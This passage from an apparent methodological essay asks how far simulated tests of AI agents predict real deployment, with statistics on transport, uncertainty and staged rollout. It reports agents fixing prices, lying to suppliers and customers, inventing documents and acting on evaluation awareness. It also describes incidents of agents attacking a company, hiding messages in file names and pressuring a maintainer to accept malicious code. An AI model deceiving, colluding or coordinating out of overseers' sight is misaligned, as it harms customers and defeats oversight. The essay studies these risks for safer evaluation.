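Fable 5 considered refusing a customer a refund and gave as a reason that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The same agent might refund a real customer. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk by an Andon Labs founder, Petersson (2026) calls the agent's reasoning "fair enough" and treats it as a serious limit on what the simulation can show.

The real rate of misconduct could be higher or lower than the rate in simulation, since evaluation awareness in general can bias results in either direction. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name of "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned that a simulation might punish collusion, and in one case declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules". An agent in a real shop might collude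 more if it saw no sign that anyone was checking.

### What the real shops showed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* was the first real-world counterpart to the simulation. For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It raised a price in response to demand only once.

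Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. They had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none had made a meaningful profit. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Others made things up to please customers, including an automated purchasing tool, a four-person pricing team and a safety inspection report.

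Agents lied in both the simulation and the real shops, but for different purposes. Fable 5 tried to pay less by falsely telling a simulated supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. The agents in the real shops mostly lied to satisfy a customer, often at the business's expense. Recording only whether agents lied would make the simulation look closer to the real shops than it was.

Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations, all managed by agents. Petersson reports that the café's first manager, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a customer a 99 per cent discount. Its replacement, GPT-5.5, was harder to manipulate, but it also turned down an influencer who offered publicity in return for something free. The café seemed to do better under GPT-5.5, but Gemini had managed it during the unusual publicity of the opening, so the results can't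 establish which model is the better manager.

None of these accounts describes a price-fixing agreement between real shops, but that is reassuring only if the agents could have made one.

| Behaviour | Simulation | Real shops | Opportunity in the real shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing prices with a rival | Repeatedly, with several models | No reported case | No competing AI shop at the same site in any account |
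| Inventing a rival quote to bargain with a supplier | Yes | No reported case | Limited; in Project Vend, Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler |
| Withholding refunds | Yes, with some Claude models | No reported case | Little; staff handled refunds for the 2025 machines |
| Telling customers falsehoods | Yes, about refunds | Yes, about tools, staff and documents | Ample |
| Accepting a bad deal | Yes, from fraudulent suppliers | Yes, from customers asking for discounts | Ample |

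The shop in Project Vend had no AI competitor. Its nearest rival was a neighboring staff fridge with free Coke Zero. The agent charged $3 for the same drink and kept that price even after a customer pointed this out. One of Andon Labs' later office deployments had three agents, but they all worked for the same business, one as chief executive and two running daily operations. In months of work together, neither of the other two tried to overrule the chief executive. That is some evidence about coordination within a firm, but agents that share a profit aren't competitors and so can't form a cartel. The shop and café presumably have human competitors nearby, whom the agents could in principle write to, but Petersson describes no such contact.

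The models differed as well. Most of the mistakes reported from the early machines involved Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Andon Labs began reporting cartels with Opus 4.6. In the simulation, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude on ethical grounds. So even if the early machines had faced AI competitors, a simulation using the same models might have predicted few cartels or none.

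A fair comparison would put two machines in one building, give each its own agent and profits, and let the agents email each other. The same models would then run in Arena with the same products and costs. Price-fixing between competing businesses is illegal in most countries, so staff would have to stop any agreement before it affected customers. The test could therefore compare how often agents proposed and accepted such agreements, but not how long they lasted.

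### Incidents and the missing denominator

Some groups of agents have already coordinated in harmful ways with effects outside any test. In August 2026, Anderson reviewed three such incidents.

In the first case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They left messages for one another in file names on a compromised internal system, shared attack methods and began to call themselves a "swarm". In the second, Claude Mythos 5 agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories, and some used accounts that others had created. In the third, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to different Claude agents.

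Only the GTG-1002 case was an ordinary deployment, and people had planned the coordination in it. The other two cases began as tests but had effects outside the tests. They are good evidence that agents can find channels nobody meant them to have, which a simulation with a fixed list of channels might miss.

The Hugging Face incident also includes a possible case of conformity, in which one agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing the same. But Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so its peers may have changed its behaviour or merely given it an excuse. Finding out which would require a comparison with similar agents that had found the same security flaw but seen no messages. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and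 used models with weaker safeguards against hacking.

Nor do three incidents give a rate. Suppose agents have N opportunities to do something harmful and do it with probability p each time, and that someone detects and publishes each case with probability d. The expected number of published incidents is

N × p × d

If d is 10 per cent, we would expect one published incident from 1,000 opportunities with a 1 per cent chance of harm each, or from a million opportunities with a 0.001 per cent chance each. Incident reports usually give neither N nor d, so we can't use them to tell these cases apart. Counting incidents over several years doesn't solve the problem, because companies deploy more agents each year and may become better at noticing what they do.

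An incident can still be the starting point for an experiment that measures p. A Gemini agent at one of Andon Labs' radio stations agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. Because this happened only once, the company copied the station's history up to the request and had different models continue from there in a simulation. Petersson reports that Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90 per cent of 25 trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. According to Petersson, agents in such copies show much less awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

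Zero in 25 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. The figures also estimate only the chance that a model plays the song when a listener at that station asks for it. To predict how often listeners would hear the song, the operator would need to know how often they ask. Andon Labs could study collusion the same way by copying the San Francisco shop's history and adding an email from a neighbouring shop that suggests a minimum price. The trials would show how often the agent accepts such an offer, but Andon Labs would need the shop's real correspondence to learn how often it receives one.

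## Calculating and reporting how far the finding carries

A transport formula combines experimental results with the company's records to predict how agents will behave in the target setting. The experiment measures how readily an agent goes along with its colleagues in each kind of situation. It can't measure how often each situation arises at work, so those frequencies come from the records. The records can't usually replace the experiment, because they seldom show what an agent would have decided without seeing the other verdicts.

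### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduce the formula with an imaginary medical trial in Los Angeles. The researchers have measured the effect of a treatment in each age group and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can keep the result for each age group and average the results again using New York's ages:

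P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The expression do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment rather than observing who chose it. The asterisk marks New York, and Σ_z means adding up over all age groups. The formula multiplies the chance of the outcome in each Los Angeles age group by the share of New Yorkers in that age group, then adds up the products.

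For the invoice company, x is showing an agent that most of its colleagues have approved a forged invoice, y is the agent giving up its own correct verdict to join them, and z is whether the colleagues are unanimous. Suppose an experiment finds that agents give up their verdict 40 per cent of the time against a unanimous group and 15 per cent of the time when one colleague dissents. The company's records show that the colleagues are unanimous in only 20 per cent of such cases. The predicted rate is

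0.40 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.20

or 20 per cent. An experimenter who had tested only unanimous groups would have predicted twice as much.

The gap between 40 and 15 per cent in this invented example resembles what Asch found with students. But Soffer and colleagues found that one correct peer barely changed the average conformity of their twelve models. For agents like those, reweighting by unanimity would barely change the prediction, and the company would need to find out what does affect their conformity.

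### What has to be true for the formula to work

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A list of differences between an office and a laboratory covers only the threats. To calculate how far the finding carries, the company also has to state what it assumes stays the same.

They propose drawing a diagram of causes and effects, with an extra arrow pointing to each factor that may work differently in the target setting. Leaving out an arrow means explicitly claiming that the two settings are the same in that respect. In the invoice example, the company allows the share of unanimous groups to differ, but claims that an agent facing a unanimous group reacts in the office as it did in the experiment. If the agents suspected a test in the experiment, and suspicion made them more independent, that claim is false and 20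 per cent is too low. The company could correct the prediction by including suspicion in z, but only if it had measured conformity with and without suspicion and could estimate how often its agents are suspicious at work.

Conditions can also occur together. Suppose the 40 per cent came from clear documents, but colleagues in the office are unanimous mainly on blurred scans, where agents give up their verdict 70 per cent of the time. The prediction rises to 26 per cent, even though the share of unanimous groups hasn't changed. The company therefore needs to know how often each combination of conditions occurs.

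The formula can fail even when the company has measured z correctly in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of researchers who record people's language skills instead of their age. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with equal skills may differ in age and so respond differently to the treatment. Similarly, agents in the experiment may have conformed more on long invoices only because those invoices were hard to read. If the long invoices in the office are easy to read, the experiment's rate for long invoices doesn't apply to them.

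Another problem arises when x changes z. When an agent gives up its verdict, the group becomes more unanimous, which makes the next agent more likely to conform. If the company counted unanimous groups while its agents worked separately, the count would be too low for agents that can see one another's marks. If connecting the agents raised the unanimous share from 20 to 50 per cent, for example, the predicted rate would rise from 20 to 27.5 per cent. Pearl and Bareinboim correct for this by weighting by P*(z|do(x)), the shares that occur once x is in place. The company can measure these shares only by connecting the agents.

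Every condition that occurs in the office must also occur in the experiment. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states this requirement explicitly for reweighting the test scores of single models to match a deployment. If a condition is common in the office but rare in the experiment, the prediction is imprecise. With 100 independent trials of unanimous groups and 100 of groups with a dissenter, the 20 per cent prediction has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 180 unanimous trials and 20 with a dissenter, the standard error doubles to about 6 points, because the 20 trials with a dissenter determine four-fifths of the prediction.

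Finally, the shares come from the past. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that specifying a distribution doesn't establish that future interactions will follow it. The company should calculate the prediction for a range of shares instead of relying on last quarter's. If u is the unanimous share, the predicted rate is

0.15 + 0.25u

so a rise of 10 percentage points in unanimity adds 2.5 points to the rate. If the company would make the same decision at 17.5 per cent as at 27.5 per cent, it doesn't need to know whether u is closer to 10 or to 50 per cent.

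### When a small change reverses the result

A 2.5-point change in a prediction is tolerable, but a whole group's behaviour can change much more abruptly. In the opinion study, a group could stay stuck on the side its members didn't favour only if the size of their bias, h, was below a threshold that rises with β, the pull of the majority.

Suppose h is 0.2 in the experiment and in the office, but β is 3 in the experiment and 1.5 in the office.

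| | β = 3 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agent picks its favoured side against a 45-to-5 majority | 3% | 14% |
| Boundary for h | 0.434 | 0.138 |
| Can a group with h = 0.2 stay stuck? | Yes | No |

The outcome changes when β is about 1.72. If the company estimated β at 1.9 with a margin of error of 0.3, it would therefore not know which of the two outcomes to expect.

β can change with seemingly minor details, such as the wording that introduces the list of opinions. De Marzo and colleagues tried five introductions on three models and three pairs of opinions. The response curve kept its shape, but β and h shifted enough that a pair could cross the boundary. The researchers also compared larger and smaller models from three families. In each family, the larger model had the higher β for most pairs, although the difference was pronounced in only one. Groups of agents that recover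 from mistakes today could therefore get stuck in them after a company upgrades the model.

The boundary also affects how the company should use the transport formula. It should work out what happens to groups under each condition and then average those outcomes, rather than average β first. Suppose half of its cases have a β of 3 and the other half a β of 1.5. Only half of the groups with h = 0.2 can get stuck. The average β is 2.25, for which the boundary is about 0.32, so using the average would give the wrong result that all of them can.

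### How many observations there are

De Marzo and colleagues ran 25 groups of 50 agents from each starting split. Each split provides 25 observations of which side a group ends on, not 1,250, because the agents in a group influenced one another.

Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when researchers count such observations as independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises engineers to find the level at which the experiment restarts independently, reduce each run to one number, and calculate the uncertainty across runs. If all 25 groups end on the wrong side, the true rate could still be as low as 89 per cent. Treating the agents as 1,250 independent observations would put the lower limit at 99.8 per cent.

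Starting with identical agents doesn't avoid the problem. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, then repeat a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Their answers changed by a total of 1.68 points across five traits, compared with 0.76 for copies that received the same briefing but didn't talk. The answers of copies that wrote alone instead changed by 1.45 points, so much of the shift may come from producing a lot of text rather than from interaction.

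A shift in the average shows that the agents have changed, but it doesn't show that agents in the same group have become alike, for which the evidence is weaker. The correlation between agents in the same group ranged from slightly below zero to 0.129, depending on the topic and condition. By the formula used for judges with shared errors, eight agents with the highest correlation provided about as much information as four independent ones, and fifty would provide about as much as seven. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the estimate but calculating its uncertainty from whole groups.

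The number of runs matters most when nothing goes wrong. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, consider small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect under study. If there are n independent patients and no events, the upper 95 per cent limit on the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 60 runs and no failures, the limit is 4.9 per cent. The quick approximation 3/n gives 5 per cent. If the office makes 10,000 group decisions a year, 60 runs without a failure are compatible with nearly 500 failures a year. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes almost 3,000.

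Those runs must also be independent in the way the claim requires. Sixty groups that all judged the same forged invoice give an upper limit on the failure rate for that invoice, but little evidence about other forgeries. When a study reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many cases they studied and for how long. An experimenter who checked only the final vote would have recorded no failure for a group that approved the forgery and reversed its decision an hour later, although a real office might already have paid the invoice by then.

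### Safety factors

These limits cover only chance variation within the experiment. To allow for the difference between a simulation and the real system, Reid and colleagues suggest a safety factor, n. If the failure rate in the simulation is p, the company plans for a failure rate of p × n. They advise a small factor for a well-tested simulation of a restricted setting and a large one for a complex setting.

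If the simulated failure rate is 2 per cent, multiplying it by a factor of 3 gives a predicted rate of 6 per cent, and a factor of 10 gives 20 per cent. Reid and colleagues base the choice of factor on the company's confidence in the simulation. That is a matter of judgement, so two careful people could choose 3 and 10 and have no way to settle the disagreement. Multiplying a simulated rate of zero still gives zero, so after 60 runs without a failure the company should multiply the upper limit of 5 per cent instead. No moderate factor allows for a group that crosses the boundary between recovering and staying stuck, because its failure rate may jump from almost zero to almost 100 per cent.

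The company can replace some of this judgement with measurement by checking how far off its earlier predictions were. OpenAI has done this for ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

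Across three models, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A safety factor of 5 would have been enough for most of the 20 behaviours but far too small for this one.

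Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live system, rather than to changes in what users asked. That is encouraging, since a company can improve its test software but can't control its users. But overall, the method's predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a company most needs to predict.

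A factor measured on chat may not suit agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. For six behaviours typical of agent work, such as misreporting which tasks were complete, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Neither study involved groups of agents, so the invoice company will have to record its own predictions and compare each with what happens. If its first ten predictions were too low by a factor of up to 4, it has a reason to use 4 for the eleventh, provided the new case resembles the old ones.

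### Testing in stages

Such a record needs predictions that nobody can adjust afterwards. Before connecting its agents to anything, the company should write down the rate it expects, the range it would accept and what it will do if the result falls outside that range. For example, it might expect agents to give up a correct verdict in 20 per cent of cases and decide not to proceed if the rate exceeds 30 per cent.

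*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) shows why it matters to set criteria before seeing the data. Its developers had built a monitor for a system of agents and had to decide when to let it raise real alarms. They wanted to release their work and had seen excess caution leave useful safeguards switched off indefinitely, but they also feared a flood of false alarms. Before reading the trial data, they set three conditions for release: no recurring pattern of false alarms, sustainable running costs, and either at least one real fault caught or no alarms at all. The last condition is weak evidence, since a monitor that can't detect anything would also stay silent, and the developers accept that a silent monitor's value remains unproven. Writing a prediction down first keeps people from changing the criteria to fit the results, but it covers only the failures they thought of.

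The next stage is a trial in what engineers call shadow mode. The agents receive the office's real invoices and see one another's marks, but the existing staff and software still make every decision. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk medical uses because it tests accuracy without endangering patients. The invoice company can also measure conformity directly here by giving each disputed invoice to a second copy of the agent that can't see the other marks.

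The main weakness of shadow mode is that the agents' verdicts have no consequences. No supplier complains about a rejected invoice, and no fraudster learns which forgeries get through. The agents may also notice that the payments don't match their decisions. Another problem is that rare events take a long time to observe. If the office receives 5,000 invoices a month and one in 1,000 is forged, it will take a year to see 60 forgeries. The company can speed this up by adding its own forgeries, but then it is measuring how agents react to forgeries its staff can imagine.

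After that, the company can let the agents decide a small number of real cases, chosen at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends this step for safety-critical systems only after a shadow trial has shown that the risk is limited. Randomising individual invoices wouldn't work well here, because what agents learn from a colleague's mark on one invoice may affect how they handle the next. The company could instead let the agents see one another's marks on only half the days, chosen at random, and clear their notes before each day starts.

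Each day then counts as one observation. With 40 days, and error rates that typically vary by 10 percentage points from day to day, the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points, but would probably miss a difference of 3 points. Emptying the notes also removes anything that builds up over months, such as a bad precedent that agents keep looking up. If the company limits the trial to invoices under 500 euros, the result applies only to invoices of that size. Reid and colleagues add that people usually supervise a pilot more closely than the full system, which can hide coordination failures that appear once the supervisors leave.

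Full deployment therefore needs monitoring and a stopping rule. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires an explicit stopping condition and a statement of who has the authority to stop. Suppose the company can tolerate wrong verdicts in 2 per cent of group decisions, and halts the agents if it finds nine errors within the first 200 decisions. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, this rule will halt them needlessly about one time in 50. If the rate is 5 per cent, it will halt them about two times in three, and at 10 per cent almost always.

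The rule depends on someone finding the errors. If staff notice only half of them, a true rate of 5 per cent looks like 2.5 per cent, and the rule will halt the agents less than one time in ten. Approved forgeries are especially easy to miss, because a fraudster who gets paid has no reason to report the mistake. The company should therefore have people check a random sample of approvals, including those that every agent agreed on.

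Stopping also can't undo some damage, since restoring the old settings doesn't bring back money that has left the account. And the evidence no longer holds when the system changes, such as when a model supplier replaces a version or an employee rewords a prompt. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* treats each changed version as a new candidate that must pass the tests again. Repeating every stage after every edit would be impractical for most companies, but repeating the laboratory runs takes few resources, and a changed result there is a good reason to repeat the other stages.

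### A model statement

The statement below uses this section's invented figures. It separates the company's observations from its prediction and gives the conditions under which the prediction no longer applies.

> The company tested groups of fifty copies of Model A, version 3, on forged invoices, and the agents gave reasons before answering. When most colleagues had approved a forgery, an agent that had rejected it when judging alone switched to approving it in 40 per cent of runs if the colleagues were unanimous and in 15 per cent if one dissented. Each condition had 100 independent runs, each with a new group and a different invoice. In the office's records for September to November, colleagues were unanimous in 20 per cent of comparable cases. The company therefore expects agents to give up a correct verdict in about 20 per cent of such cases, with a sampling error of 6 percentage points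 either way. If colleagues were unanimous in half the cases, the figure would be 27.5 per cent. This prediction assumes that agents react to a given majority in the office as they did in the test, and that the documents are equally hard to read. Agents mentioned a possible test in 12 per cent of runs. Leaving those runs out changed neither rate by more than 2 points, but some agents may have suspected a test without mentioning it. In 60 further runs, five of the fifty agents began by approving the forgery. No group ended with a majority for approval, though the true rate for groups like these could be as high as 5 per cent. The company has not tested invoices above 500 euros, notes kept for longer than a day, suppliers' agents, or fraudsters who adapt to the system. The prediction no longer applies if the model, the prompt, the number of agents or what they can see of one another changes.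 The head of accounts will halt the agents if staff find nine wrong verdicts in the first 200 group decisions.
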